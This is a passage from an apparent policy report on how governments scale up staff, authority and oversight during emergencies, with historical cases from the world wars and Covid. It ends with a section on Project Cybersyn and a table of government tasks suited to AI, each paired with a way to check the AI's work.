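Mao and colleagues also pooled the reports of people who had worked alone, to see what the same number of workers would produce without teamwork. Small pools generally scored higher than teams of the same size. But the pools' scores peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then fell, and with 16 or more people the teams averaged 0.535 and the pools 0.348. The pooled reports included more of the real events, but they also accumulated mistakes that teammates could have corrected.

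This is good evidence that a large team can be worth having when its members can see and fix one another's work. It is weaker evidence for putting everybody in one team, because nobody edited the pooled reports. A government might get much of the same benefit by letting analysts work separately and having one person merge the results. The experiment also had only four teams at each of the three largest sizes. Everyone started within minutes of one another, so it does not test Brooks's claim about adding people to a late project.

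The largest teams roughly matched a map that 18 to 32 volunteers, some of them experienced, had taken twelve hours to make during the real typhoon. The two settings differed in several ways, but the result suggests that a shared tool and a clear task can make up for much inexperience. Tweets are easier to divide among people than crisis decisions, because a wrong entry on a map does not usually change what the other entries should be.

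### How the Incident Command System grows and shrinks

Firefighters in California developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after crews from different places had struggled to work together on wildfires that no single fire service could handle. The system later became part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the US government's framework for emergencies. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* (Ansell and Keller, 2014) reports that every federal agency had to use it, as did any state or local body that accepted federal money for preparedness.

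It works like this:

1. The senior officer who arrives first becomes the incident commander and is responsible for every function.
2. As the work grows, the commander appoints section chiefs. Operations does the work on the ground, planning follows the situation and prepares the next steps, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance handles costs and claims.
3. The commander fills only the positions the task requires. Under the rules in FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), the next level up does the work of any position left empty.
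4. A supervisor with too many subordinates appoints supervisors beneath them or moves some people elsewhere.
5. If a more experienced officer arrives, command may pass to that person, but there is always a single chain of command.
6. When the work declines, the commander closes the units that are no longer needed.

Officers for public information, safety and liaison with other organizations report directly to the commander.

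The recommended span of control is five subordinates per supervisor, within a range of three to seven. FEMA's *NIMS Management* calls this a guideline and says incidents often need very different ratios. Garicano's model helps explain why. Crews searching a collapsed building have more questions for their supervisor than people handing out bottled water do, so one supervisor can manage fewer of them.

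One California wildfire shows how fast the structure can grow. Dispatchers sent about 65 people within three minutes of the first call, and more than 950 within 80 minutes. If each supervisor manages five people, that growth requires going from four levels to six in little over an hour. More than 7,000 firefighters from 458 agencies in 12 states eventually took part. They avoided the delays that Brooks's law predicts from adding people because they had learned both the job and the structure beforehand. A firefighter from another state could become a section chief without needing the role explained.

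Fieldwork in a fire department suggests further reasons for the system's flexibility. Commanders could create roles and move people between them without redesigning the whole organization. Crews could improvise within limits, much as in mission command. Officers made sure to brief whoever was taking over, so a new commander did not have to start again.

### Where incident command works badly

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, by Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, examined the system's use in nine disasters. It worked best when the responders already formed a community, the demands were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged. According to Ansell and Keller, the researchers found that responders formed a single command after the Oklahoma City bombing, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the Pentagon, but not after the attack on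 the World Trade Center or Hurricane Floyd. A clear perimeter and earlier training made a single command more likely. Some of the disasters where none formed were also among the larger and more confusing ones, so the comparison cannot show that training alone would have been enough.

Success with routine fires may have made the Incident Command System less able to handle rare disasters. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) argues that successive revisions let important management functions atrophy. Long-range planning is a likely example, since crews seldom need it for a fire that will be out by evening.

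The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had a different problem with incident command, which caused confusion when the agency tried it during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. One public health official asked the researchers, "Are we firemen now?" Before it adopted incident command, the agency had organized its response to the 2003 SARS outbreak as nine teams of experts. It kept adding teams until one leadership group was overseeing 15 of them and several smaller groups, three times the recommended span.

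In the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the CDC followed the standard chart. This put its scientists in a technical unit beneath the planning section. But the agency's main job in a pandemic is to find out what is happening and advise others, while states and hospitals do most of the practical work. That summer it moved the scientists into five task forces reporting directly to the incident manager:

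- epidemiology and laboratories
- community measures
- medical care
- vaccines
- coordination with the states

Operations, planning, logistics and finance went under a chief of staff. A new deputy oversaw public information, policy and "Team B", a group that helped check decisions. Counting the deputy and the chief of staff, the incident manager now had seven direct reports, the top of FEMA's range.

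Ansell and Keller judge this adaptation a success, based partly on what researchers working inside the agency saw that autumn. They could not know how those months would have gone under the old structure, and the pandemic turned out milder than many had feared. But their explanation is convincing. The people whose work is the bottleneck in the response should have the most direct access to the leader. In a pandemic, those people are often the scientists.

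Few studies compare places with and without an incident command system. *Iranian primary healthcare system’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a June 2020 survey of 60 health districts, in which the 41 with an active system scored higher on managing the response. The scores covered activities the system itself prescribes, such as coordination and planning, not patient recovery. Better-run districts may also have been more likely to activate the system.

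### Signs that a body has outgrown its structure

Meeting hours are one warning sign that is fairly easy to count. A one-hour meeting of 20 people every weekday takes 100 hours a week, the working time of two and a half full-time staff. The meeting may be worth that time, but if total meeting hours rise every week while the number of decisions does not, too many people probably depend on one another's work.

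Another sign is that the same kind of question keeps going to the top, usually because officials lack either a rule or the authority to apply it. The last is a rising demand for reports. Leaders can easily mistake all three for a shortage of staff, but if they hire more people, the new staff will also need to attend the meetings.

When the work divides cleanly, splitting it among smaller teams is the most effective way to reduce coordination. A team of 20 has 190 possible pairs. Four teams of five have 40, and the four team leaders add another six. But the gain depends on how the work is divided, and the work of Britain's four Covid implementation groups overlapped too much. Before dividing a team, leaders should record for a few days who needs to work with whom, then put those people together.

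Teams that still depend on each other can standardize what they hand over, in what form and when. For example, if every hospital that requests a generator after a storm states its location, the power it needs and the hours of fuel it has left, the logistics team can act without phoning back. Forms are bad at conveying surprises, so each one should also have a space for anything unusual and the phone number of someone who can explain it.

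Removing work is often the quickest remedy, although leaders may resist it because they like to be well informed. Suppose 30 organizations each submit two reports a day, and each report takes two hours of work. That adds up to 120 hours a day, or the work of 15 people. If the situation has slowed enough that one report a day is sufficient, cancelling the other frees the equivalent of seven or eight people who already know the job.

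## How fast governments have expanded in past emergencies

When reorganizing the existing staff is not enough, a government has to grow. The doubling time is how long a body would take to double in size at its average rate of growth, and it allows a comparison between a new office and a whole civil service. If a body has *N*₁ people at the start of a period of length *t* and *N*₂ at the end, then

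doubling time = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A body that grows from 100 people to 800 in a year has doubled three times, so its doubling time is four months.

### Staff numbers in two world wars

Britain set up its Ministry of Munitions in June 1915 because the army was short of shells and most other weapons. Fifteen months later it had just over 5,000 people on its central staff, according to *The British Empire at War*. By June 1918 its London headquarters had 16,809 (Hansard, 1918). That is a 3.4-fold increase in 21 months, or a doubling every 12 months.

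The result depends somewhat on whom the ministry counted. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1919) gives 25,144 headquarters staff at the Armistice in November 1918. The ministry is unlikely to have grown by half from 16,809 in the last five months of the war, so the two figures probably cover different groups of offices. Arming All Sides' *A Businessman's Organization* mentions estimates of 65,000. Using 25,144 instead of 16,809 shortens the doubling time only to 11 months, so "about a year" is fairly safe for the period after September 1916.

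| Body | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Munitions headquarters | 5,000 (September 1916) | 16,809 (June 1918) | 12 months |
| War Office | Under 2,000 (August 1914) | Over 22,000 (late 1918) | About 14 months |
| US federal civilian staff | 699,000 (1940) | 2,935,000 (1943) | 17 months |
| – of which military departments | 256,000 | 2,200,000 | 12 months |
| – of which all other agencies | 443,000 | 735,000 | 49 months |

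The War Office figures come from The Long, Long Trail's *The organisation and functions of the War Office*, and the American ones, which exclude the Post Office, from OPM's *Executive Branch Civilian Employment Since 1940*. Most of the American growth was in the military departments, which employed huge numbers of civilians in shipyards and arsenals. The rest of the government grew by only two-thirds in three years. Measured from 1940 to 1945, the doubling time for all federal civilian staff is 26 months instead of 17, because growth slowed sharply after 1943. Britain's civil service grew more slowly still in the Second World War. Excluding the Post Office and industrial workers, it roughly tripled between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of about three years.

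New bodies grow much faster at first, but their doubling time cannot be calculated from a starting staff of zero. Time's *The New OPA* reports that the Office of Price Administration (OPA), which controlled American prices and rationing, had 48,500 paid employees and 50,000 volunteers in 1943. President Franklin Roosevelt had created its forerunner about two years earlier, in April 1941. If the forerunner began with 100 people, the paid staff doubled every 2.7 months on average. If it began with 1,000, they doubled every 4.3 months.

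### Staff beside output

Headcount is a poor measure of a government's capacity to decide. In April 1918 the Ministry of Munitions had 3,950 administrative staff and 10,870 clerks at its headquarters (Hansard (1918)), and 1,572 of the administrative staff had technical duties. Only a small fraction of these staff can have been making consequential decisions.

Output did not follow staff numbers closely either. British factories delivered about 6 million shells in 1915, 46 million in 1916 and 76 million in 1917, with the steepest rise coming when the ministry was at its smallest. Deliveries fell somewhat in 1918, while the ministry's headquarters kept growing. In 1914 the army had about 60 guns and howitzers of six-inch calibre or more. By the end of 1918 it had received about 7,500 heavy guns and howitzers, according to *Munitions of War*. The ministry took on other work as the war went on,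 so the later recruits were not necessarily idle.

One of the Ministry of Munitions' most important decisions needed hardly any staff. On 5 June 1915 the War Office told the new ministry that its duties would begin only when it received the army's requirements. Lloyd George (1933), the first minister of munitions, recalls in *War Memoirs of David Lloyd George 1915-1916* that he ignored this limit. On 19 and 20 June he met a handful of British and French officials and officers in Boulogne. A French colonel who had watched the artillery along the whole front persuaded him that trench warfare needed far more heavy guns. By August he was ordering enough for 100 divisions, although the War Office was planning for 70, and he refused to cancel the orders when it objected.

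Memoirists tend to flatter themselves, and Lloyd George disliked the generals he was overruling, but the dates are still informative. He made the decision within about ten weeks of taking office, but the guns took much longer. In June 1916 he told an Allied conference that the ministry was sending heavy guns to France, but "nothing like" what Haig wanted.

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) had the opposite problem, a large staff that struggled to decide. Its administrator resigned in December 1942, and businesses then flooded it with requests for higher prices. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the US budget bureau's history of the war, quotes observers who found that important policy questions were taking longer than ever to settle. The agency was also still training its staff some twenty months after it began. Its *A Manual of Price Control* (1943) collects lectures that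 it gave to its price staff between December 1942 and March 1943.

On 8 April 1943 Roosevelt ordered the agency to allow only price increases that the law required. By the end of June it had set maximum prices for about 1,000 grocery items in roughly 200 cities, according to *Coordinating the War Agencies*. A firm rule from the president probably helped more than extra staff would have, because officials no longer had to argue each request on its merits. The government also introduced food subsidies in those months, which made lower prices easier to impose.

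### America's three-year search for authority

The United States took far longer to decide who should direct war production than to hire people for it. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, follows the succession of agencies:

| Body | Began | Authority in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Commission | Late May 1940 | Seven advisers with no chair, who could not give orders |
| Office of Production Management | 7 January 1941 | Two heads, without control over civilian production |
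| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Late August 1941 | Could divide up scarce materials, but others appealed to the president |
| War Production Board | 16 January 1942 | Wide powers on paper, with military buying left to the Army and Navy |
| Office of War Mobilization | 27 May 1943 | Settled disputes between agencies with the president's backing |

Roosevelt could revive the Advisory Commission within days because a 1916 law already provided for it. But when he called for 50,000 aircraft a year in 1940, nobody told the commission which types to build. Knudsen led the Office of Production Management jointly with Sidney Hillman, a union leader. Businessmen and military buyers sometimes spent weeks going from one of the office's divisions to another to get a decision.

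Car production was the clearest test of each body's authority, because carmakers used much of the country's rubber and steel. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the OPA's forerunner, ordered cuts in future car production. The Office of Production Management believed the decision belonged to it, and Roosevelt had to settle the dispute in August. The argument ended quickly after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December. One of Nelson's first orders as head of the War Production Board was to stop car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February 1942, 25 days after the board began.

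Nelson still could not settle the larger disputes. His board grew to 20,000 people, but in March and April 1942 he signed orders that left most decisions about finished weapons to the armed services. He also let a separate commission control manpower. Senator Truman thought Nelson had much more authority than he used, and threatened to create a stronger body by law if Roosevelt did not create one (Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Office of War Mobilization (and Reconversion)* (1996)).

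Roosevelt's solution was a small office in the White House. In October 1942 he made James Byrnes, a Supreme Court justice, director of economic stabilization, with a handful of assistants. Byrnes waited for agencies to disagree and then decided between them, much like a court of appeal. Other disputes soon came to him too, and the Office of War Mobilization made this wider role official. Like Lloyd George's War Cabinet, the office saved time because its decisions were final.

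Historians disagree about how much of the three years was avoidable. The Army's planners had recommended a single administrator throughout the 1930s, and Gropman thinks Roosevelt wasted years before returning to much the same design. *Coordinating the War Agencies* argues that the centralized control critics demanded in 1940 was neither essential nor possible until Pearl Harbor. It was written at the budget bureau, which had a stake in the answer because it had helped Roosevelt design the agencies.

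They are probably right about 1940. Congress feared that the president was drawing the country into a war, and unions and farmers opposed the Army's plan. The argument is much weaker for 1942, when the country was at war and Nelson's legal powers were already broad. Even counting from Pearl Harbor, the government took more than seventeen months to create an office that could settle disputes for the president.

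American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, only months after the Office of War Mobilization opened, so most of the increase came under its predecessors. Their weak authority did not stop production, but it did cause waste. Some locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the government helped build factories that had no prospect of getting enough raw materials.

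The War Production Board's best remedy for this was a new procedure, the Controlled Materials Plan. Every manufacturer listed the steel, copper and aluminium that each product required. The figures went up through the main contractors to the agency buying the goods, and then to the board. Each quarter, the board compared the total with the expected supply and gave every agency a share, which the agency divided among its contractors. This replaced constant arguments over whose order was most urgent with one large decision every three months. The board announced the plan in November 1942, but the plan took full effect only in the third quarter of 1943, about eighteen months after the board began.

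### Test and Trace: thousands of staff with little to do

England's NHS Test and Trace service, which tested people for Covid and traced their contacts, hired much faster than any wartime agency. In mid-May 2020 the health department signed contracts for about 3,000 health professionals and 18,000 call handlers. The service opened on 28 May, but on 17 June the health professionals were busy for 4% of their paid time and the call handlers for 1%, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020).

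At 1% utilization, 18,000 people do as much work as 180 working full time. Even at the 50% utilization the service later adopted as a target, 360 call handlers could have done the work.

The department had assumed that each infected person would name 10 to 30 contacts, but the average was 2.4. Twice as many people as expected gave their details online. Estimates of the number of tracing staff needed had ranged from a few thousand to more than 80,000, so some spare capacity was sensible. An epidemic can double in days, and delays in tracing contacts make it worse.

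The contract was harder to defend. It ran for three months and did not let the department change the number of call handlers. On 18 May, just after signing, the department's modelling suggested that it would need about 13,000 handlers at first and only 3,000 by July. The department could not reduce the number until new terms took effect on 17 August, when it cut the number to 12,000. A smaller first contract with an option to expand would have cost less and kept most of the protection against a surge.

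The idle tracers also could not help in the laboratories, where the service was overloaded. When schools and universities reopened in September, demand for tests rose far beyond what officials had planned for. Call handlers were busy for no more than 5% of their time that month, while laboratories built up large backlogs and the service rationed tests. By mid-October, only 14% of people tested in person in the community got a result within 24 hours.

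Government scientists had advised that England's test and trace service needed to reach at least 80% of close contacts. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that the service reached 66% between its launch and early November 2020, then between 84% and 94% every week from 3 December to the end of April. Part of that rise came from a change in late November that allowed one call to cover a whole household, so the figures overstate how much the tracers had improved. In March 2021 the service also met its target of reaching contacts within 48 hours of someone booking a test, but only for tests taken in person, which were by then a small minority.

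It built a permanent staff much more slowly. Consultants still made up 45% of its central staff in April 2021, and there were slightly more of them than in December 2020.

### Four time scales

These cases suggest that a government should estimate the time for each part of an expansion separately:

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting authority that works | About two months: Lloyd George's gun orders | Three years: American war production |
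| Forming a core team | Days: Roosevelt's seven advisers | Eleven weeks: Britain's AI taskforce |
| Hiring the main staff | Weeks: Test and Trace's contract tracers | About two years: the OPA's 48,500 employees |
| Reaching competence | Six months: Test and Trace's contact target | Eighteen months: the Controlled Materials Plan |

The dates for competence are the least certain, because they depend on which achievement counts as competence. The steps also overlap, and a slow start on one need not delay the others. Roosevelt's agencies hired thousands of people while their leaders were still arguing over who was in charge, though many of the new staff then spent their time on that dispute.

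A reasonable guess for planning is that a new body needs one to three months to get authority and a core team if the head of government is determined, and another six to eighteen months before a large new staff works well. These figures are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, because the sample consists mostly of famous bodies that grew large, and offices that failed to recruit leave few records. Most of the cases also come from total wars, when governments could direct labour, spend almost without limit and count on public support. The United States before Pearl Harbor may be a better guide to an emergency whose seriousness people still dispute, and the search for authority was slow there.

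Modern governments can hire a call centre by contract and train its staff online, which helps most with simple, scripted work. For harder work, expanding a team that already knows the job is usually faster. Public Health England's regional teams, which traced outbreaks before the pandemic, grew from 362 people to 1,220 between May and October 2020, doubling about every three months. The recruits could learn from experienced colleagues, but those colleagues were also handling the most complicated outbreaks in the country.

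## Keeping emergency bodies accountable and closing them

A government that expands quickly usually drops some of its normal checks, because most of them come before a decision and delay it. In Britain, for example, an open competition for a public contract normally takes at least 40 to 65 days, which is too long for a hospital with two weeks' supply of masks.

| Check | How governments relax it | What it normally catches |
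|---|---|---|
| Competition for contracts | They choose a supplier directly | Inflated prices, weak suppliers, favouritism |
| Impact assessment | They publish it late or not at all | Harm to people whom officials had not considered |
| Value-for-money review | A minister orders the spending despite an official's objection | Schemes that cost more than they achieve or invite fraud |
| Legislative scrutiny | Rules take effect before the legislature debates them | Drafting errors, powers wider than the emergency needs |

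Britain relaxed several of its usual checks on government decisions in 2020. England's first lockdown rules took effect on 26 March without an impact assessment, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. The health department awarded all of its roughly 400 contracts for protective equipment without competition.

### Bounce Back Loans

The government set aside the value-for-money review for the Bounce Back Loan scheme, which the chancellor proposed on 21 April 2020 and opened on 4 May. Small businesses could borrow up to £50,000, or a quarter of their annual turnover if that was less. Banks made the loans, usually within a day or two, and the government guaranteed them in full. To save time, applicants certified their own figures and banks skipped credit checks.

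There was good reason to hurry, because a third of businesses surveyed that April expected to run out of cash within about two weeks of lockdown, and an earlier loan scheme with stricter rules had built up a backlog.

Officials knew about the danger of fraud before the launch. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020), the state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, commissioned a review that found a "very high" risk of fraud would remain whatever the lenders did. The official answerable for the business department's spending objected on all four grounds the rules allow: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. On 1 May the business secretary ordered the department in writing to go ahead. The bank completed its first detailed fraud risk assessment in October, after lenders had paid out most of the money.

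| Date | Official estimate or result |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 30% to 75% of borrowers might default |
| October 2020 | 35% to 60% might default, costing £15 billion to £26 billion |
| March 2021 | £17 billion lost, or 37% of loans (range 31% to 48%), including £4.9 billion of fraud |
| October 2021 | Advisers cut the fraud estimate from 11% of loans to 7.5% |
| June 2025 | Government had paid lenders' claims on 26% of loans, and lenders had flagged £1.88 billion as suspected fraud |

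The 2021 figures come from the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021) and the last row from the UK government's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data*. So far, the losses look lower than officials feared. If every loan in arrears or default in June 2025 also failed, the share would reach 31%, the bottom of the 2021 range, although more borrowers could still fall behind. The amount that lenders have flagged probably understates the fraud, because a bank that followed the rules gets its money back whether or not the loan was fraudulent and has little reason to investigate.

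Most of the expected loss came from honest businesses that could not repay, which no fraud check would have prevented. Some fraud was easier to stop. For the first month, nobody could tell whether a business had applied to several banks at once, and up to 2.3% of approved applications were duplicates, worth nearly £500 million if those loans were of average size. Waiting a month for a way to detect duplicates would have defeated the scheme's purpose, but lenders could perhaps have paid half of each loan immediately and the rest after a check.

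Keeping the same rules after the rush was over is harder to defend. The government extended the scheme to March 2021 under the original written order. Tom Hayhoe, whom the Treasury appointed to review Covid fraud, recommends in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) that such orders lapse after four months unless a minister renews them. That rule would have required a minister to decide again in early September 2020, when lenders still had about £10 billion to pay out.

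Recovering lost money has been slow. Hayhoe put total losses to fraud and error across Britain's Covid spending at £10.9 billion, of which the government had recovered £1.8 billion. The *Government response to the final report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* adds that the true losses are probably higher.

### The priority lane for protective equipment

More than 15,000 suppliers offered Britain protective equipment in 2020, far more than officials could assess. Between March and May, officials put offers that came through ministers, MPs and other prominent people into a separate queue, the High Priority Lane or "VIP lane". Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, compared the results:

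| | Priority lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who won a contract | 54 of 430 (13%) | 160 of 15,194 (1%) |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 of 117 (18%) | 19 of 257 (7%) |

The success rates alone do not prove favouritism. Officials who ran the lane testified that its offers were larger and more credible, and offers picked out by any good sorting method would succeed more often. But the quality problems count against that explanation. The lane's average prices were also higher, though this may be partly because officials accepted its offers earlier, when the market was most frantic.

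In January 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because it broke the duty to treat suppliers equally. The judge thought the two companies in the case would very likely have won contracts anyway. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts, but she found favourable treatment earlier in the process. Of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026), the inquiry is withholding a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until criminal proceedings end.

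Officials had to prioritise among 15,000 offers, but they were wrong to rank them by who had sent them instead of by price, quality and delivery date. The priority lane probably slowed the whole effort, since it occupied some of the most experienced buyers. According to an internal update in April 2020, it was "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought their equipment without such a lane, although they had fewer offers to sort.

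Governments across the UK spent £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Contracts awarded through the lane totalled £4.2 billion, so they can account for only part of the waste. Officials had also ordered far more than the country needed.

Secrecy made the suspicion worse. The health department missed the 30-day deadline for publishing contract details for 504 of 535 contracts, while Northern Ireland's buyers missed it for only 7 of 48. Publishing a contract after signing it does not delay the purchase, but staff in London had to compile the details by hand from several computer systems while they were still buying.

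### The Truman Committee

Oversight can also happen while the work is under way, so that nobody has to wait for it. On 1 March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the Second World War, the Senate set up a seven-member committee under Harry Truman to investigate defence contracts, with an initial budget of $15,000.

Truman first studied a Civil War congressional committee that had become notorious for second-guessing generals. He kept his own committee out of military strategy and focused it on waste, shortages and shoddy goods. After he appealed for information on the radio, thousands of people wrote in. The committee visited nine army camps and found that one in Pennsylvania had cost more than ten times the original estimate. The Army then changed how it awarded contracts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense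 Program*.

The committee also looked into aircraft engines. An inspector who had complained about rough bearings told the committee he had heard that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". Three engines ready to ship turned out to be unfit to install.

When the United States went to war in December 1941, critics in Congress and the White House wanted to dissolve the Truman Committee. Its members replied that their work had become more important, and they carried on. By 1948 the committee had held 432 public hearings and issued 51 reports, according to *A New "Truman" Committee* (2006).

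It is uncertain how much money the Truman Committee saved. The most specific figure, from the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, is an estimated $250 million on military housing. The popular figure of $15 billion was Truman's own estimate, as HistoryNet notes. The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits the committee with saving "billions" but shows no calculation, while an older Senate web page, *The Truman Committee*, gives only "millions".

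Savings of fifteen billion dollars would be about 5% of what the United States spent on the war. That is possible, but nobody knows what the government would have spent without the committee, and there is no record of which contractors behaved better because they feared a hearing. Even the housing savings alone would have paid for the committee many times over.

The committee had weaknesses too. It avoided dealing with complaints that military contractors discriminated against Black workers, and it found no wrongdoing when a senator accepted a swimming pool from a war contractor. Investigators who depend on their colleagues' votes may go easy on them, which is a reason to have independent auditors as well. In 2020 Congress required its auditors at GAO to monitor the Covid response while it was under way.

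### Handing over Operation Warp Speed

In April 2021 the US health and defence departments agreed to dissolve Operation Warp Speed by 31 December and transfer its work to the health department. They wrote a transition plan in July and met their milestones. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) nevertheless questioned whether the health department was ready. The department knew which staff it needed but had no strategy for getting them, and it was about to lose military officials with specialized skills. The Omicron variant was also causing a sharp rise in cases during the handover.

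GAO recommended that the health department develop a staffing strategy and that the Pentagon formally support the health department until it had done so. Both departments disagreed. The Pentagon said staffing was now the health department's responsibility, but that it would help if asked.

The auditors published their warning on 19 January 2022, almost three weeks after the handover. The health department did not approve a staffing strategy until June 2023, and one of its first steps was to make temporary and borrowed staff permanent. The department told the auditors that it had needed the Pentagon's help only in the early stages. By that account the handover worked, but the new office seems to have relied partly on temporary staff for about eighteen months, and a worse variant in 2022 would have been a harder test.

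The departments also had to record what they had learned. Military officials kept a "continuity book" as they worked, which was sensible because people forget details and change jobs. GAO found that the planned review would collect views from Warp Speed's staff but not from the vaccine companies. The health department later added the companies' views.

Recording a lesson does not ensure that anyone acts on it, as Britain showed when it left recommendations from Exercise Cygnus unfinished. Hayhoe therefore wants a panel, chaired by a minister and including people from outside government, to check progress on his recommendations every six months for at least two years.

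### Do emergency powers persist?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in each crisis and then shrank only part of the way back. His argument is a more careful version of the common claim that governments never give up emergency powers.

Temporary emergency powers can last for decades or become permanent. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and kept versions of it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Sixteen sections of the US Patriot Act of 2001 had a sunset clause, which meant they would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

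The two remaining sections lapsed in 2020, however, and other emergency measures have ended on time or early. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, after the two years Parliament had set. Congress ended the American national emergency over Covid in April 2023, a month earlier than President Biden had planned. After the Second World War, federal spending fell from over 40% of GDP to about 11% in 1948, only slightly more than in 1940. The Cold War then pushed it up again.

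Studies of how long government bodies last also give mixed results. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 of 175 American agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had closed by 1997. Lewis's figure is more relevant to emergency bodies, because Kaufman's method left out any agency that opened and closed between 1923 and 1973.

Temporary bodies close fairly often, especially when they are expensive and the emergency has an obvious end. Legal powers seem more likely to survive when they cost little and affect few voters. Some of what survives is useful, such as the secretariat that Hankey ran for the War Cabinet, which became the Cabinet Office.

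A sunset clause works best if the power ends unless someone acts to renew it, and if the people who use the power cannot renew it alone. American national emergencies expire after a year, but the president can renew them. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has in practice needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

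The clause also has to cover the right powers. The Coronavirus Act required a report every two months and a Commons vote every six, but MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a package. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns under a separate 1984 law, so these votes did not decide whether people could leave their homes.

### Checks that cost little time

A government in a hurry can keep several checks without delaying its decisions much. The delays below are rough estimates, except the one for background checks, which was British officials' target when buying protective equipment.

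| Check | Delay before the decision |
|---|---|
| A written order from the minister if the responsible official objects, lapsing after four months | A day or two |
| One person at the meeting whose job is to argue against the plan | Under an hour |
| A background check on each new supplier | 4 to 48 hours |
| One queue for all offers, ranked by price, quality and delivery date | None, and it may save time |
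| Publication of each contract within 30 days | None |
| Auditors who see the papers from the first week but have no veto | None |

Hayhoe proposes that a "Challenge Champion" argue against the plan. The role could become a ritual if the same junior official fills it every time, so it should go to somebody the minister would find awkward to ignore.

Hayhoe also wants every emergency scheme to set aside money at the start for cleaning up fraud and error. Five months after the Bounce Back Loan scheme launched, the business department asked for £32 million to expand its work against fraud in the scheme. The extra work would have paid for itself by preventing or recovering less than 1% of the £4.9 billion that the department thought it had lost to fraud.

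The order that creates an emergency body should also set its closing date and name the department that will inherit its staff and records. That department can then start recruiting months before the handover, while the people who know the work are still there to train their replacements.

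## Using AI to analyse, draft and decide

Emergency staff take time to hire and effort to coordinate, so governments have long hoped computers could do some of the work. Chile made an early attempt with Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, helped design it to oversee the factories that President Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalized.

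*Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on historian Eden Medina's book about the system, describes its four parts. A network of telex machines carried typed messages between the factories and the government. A program called Cyberstride checked production figures for unusual changes. The other two parts were a model of the economy for trying out policies and a futuristic operations room for displaying the results.

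In October 1972 Chilean truck owners began a national strike against President Allende. While 50,000 trucks blocked the streets of Santiago, officials used Cybersyn's telex network to guide about 200 others along open roads, according to Americas Quarterly. The rest of Cybersyn played almost no part. Its Cyberstride software ran on the project's only mainframe, and the warnings it produced arrived too late to be useful. The screens in the operations room showed hand-drawn slides.

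*Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) estimates how much the system helped. The strike cut Chile's industrial output by about 9%. Four sectors that the government had prioritised exceeded a model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. Their lead over the other 16 sectors was large, but four sectors chosen at random would show a lead that large about one time in ten. Food and beverages, which most needed coordination, gained no measurable protection. The sectors that did well tended to be state-owned and to have simple supply chains and military help with distribution, which may explain much of their success. The strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet, though the telex network had probably helped him hold out until then.

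Cyberstride's warnings were supposed to go to the factory first, so that its managers could fix the problem themselves. In practice, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. A phone could now run the software without the delay, but somebody would still have to decide who sees a warning first.

### Seven jobs for AI

Some of the tasks a government might give to AI are much easier to check than others, so it is more useful to consider each task separately than to discuss "using AI" as one decision, as governments often do.

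| Job | Example | How to tell whether the AI did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching hospital admissions for an unusual rise | Compare the alerts with what happened |
| Summarizing | Condensing 5,000 replies to a public consultation | Have people read a sample |
| Drafting options | Proposing ways to share out scarce generators | Ask experts, who may disagree |
| Forecasting | Estimating next week's demand for tests | Score the forecast against the outcome |
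| Simulation | Working through the effects of closing schools | Difficult, because the government can try only one policy |
| Checking | Looking for mistakes in a draft order | Plant mistakes and count how many it finds |
| Acting within limits | Paying flood claims below £1,000 | Audit a random sample |

Weather forecasting suits AI well because meteorologists can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. Bank runs and coups are rarer, so forecasters have fewer chances to check their predictions. Simulations of how the public would react to a lockdown are even harder to test, so they are more useful for identifying questions to investigate than for answering them.

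### What governments use now

Most of the British government's own AI tools summarize or extract information. A team called the Incubator for AI built several of them and named the set Humphrey.

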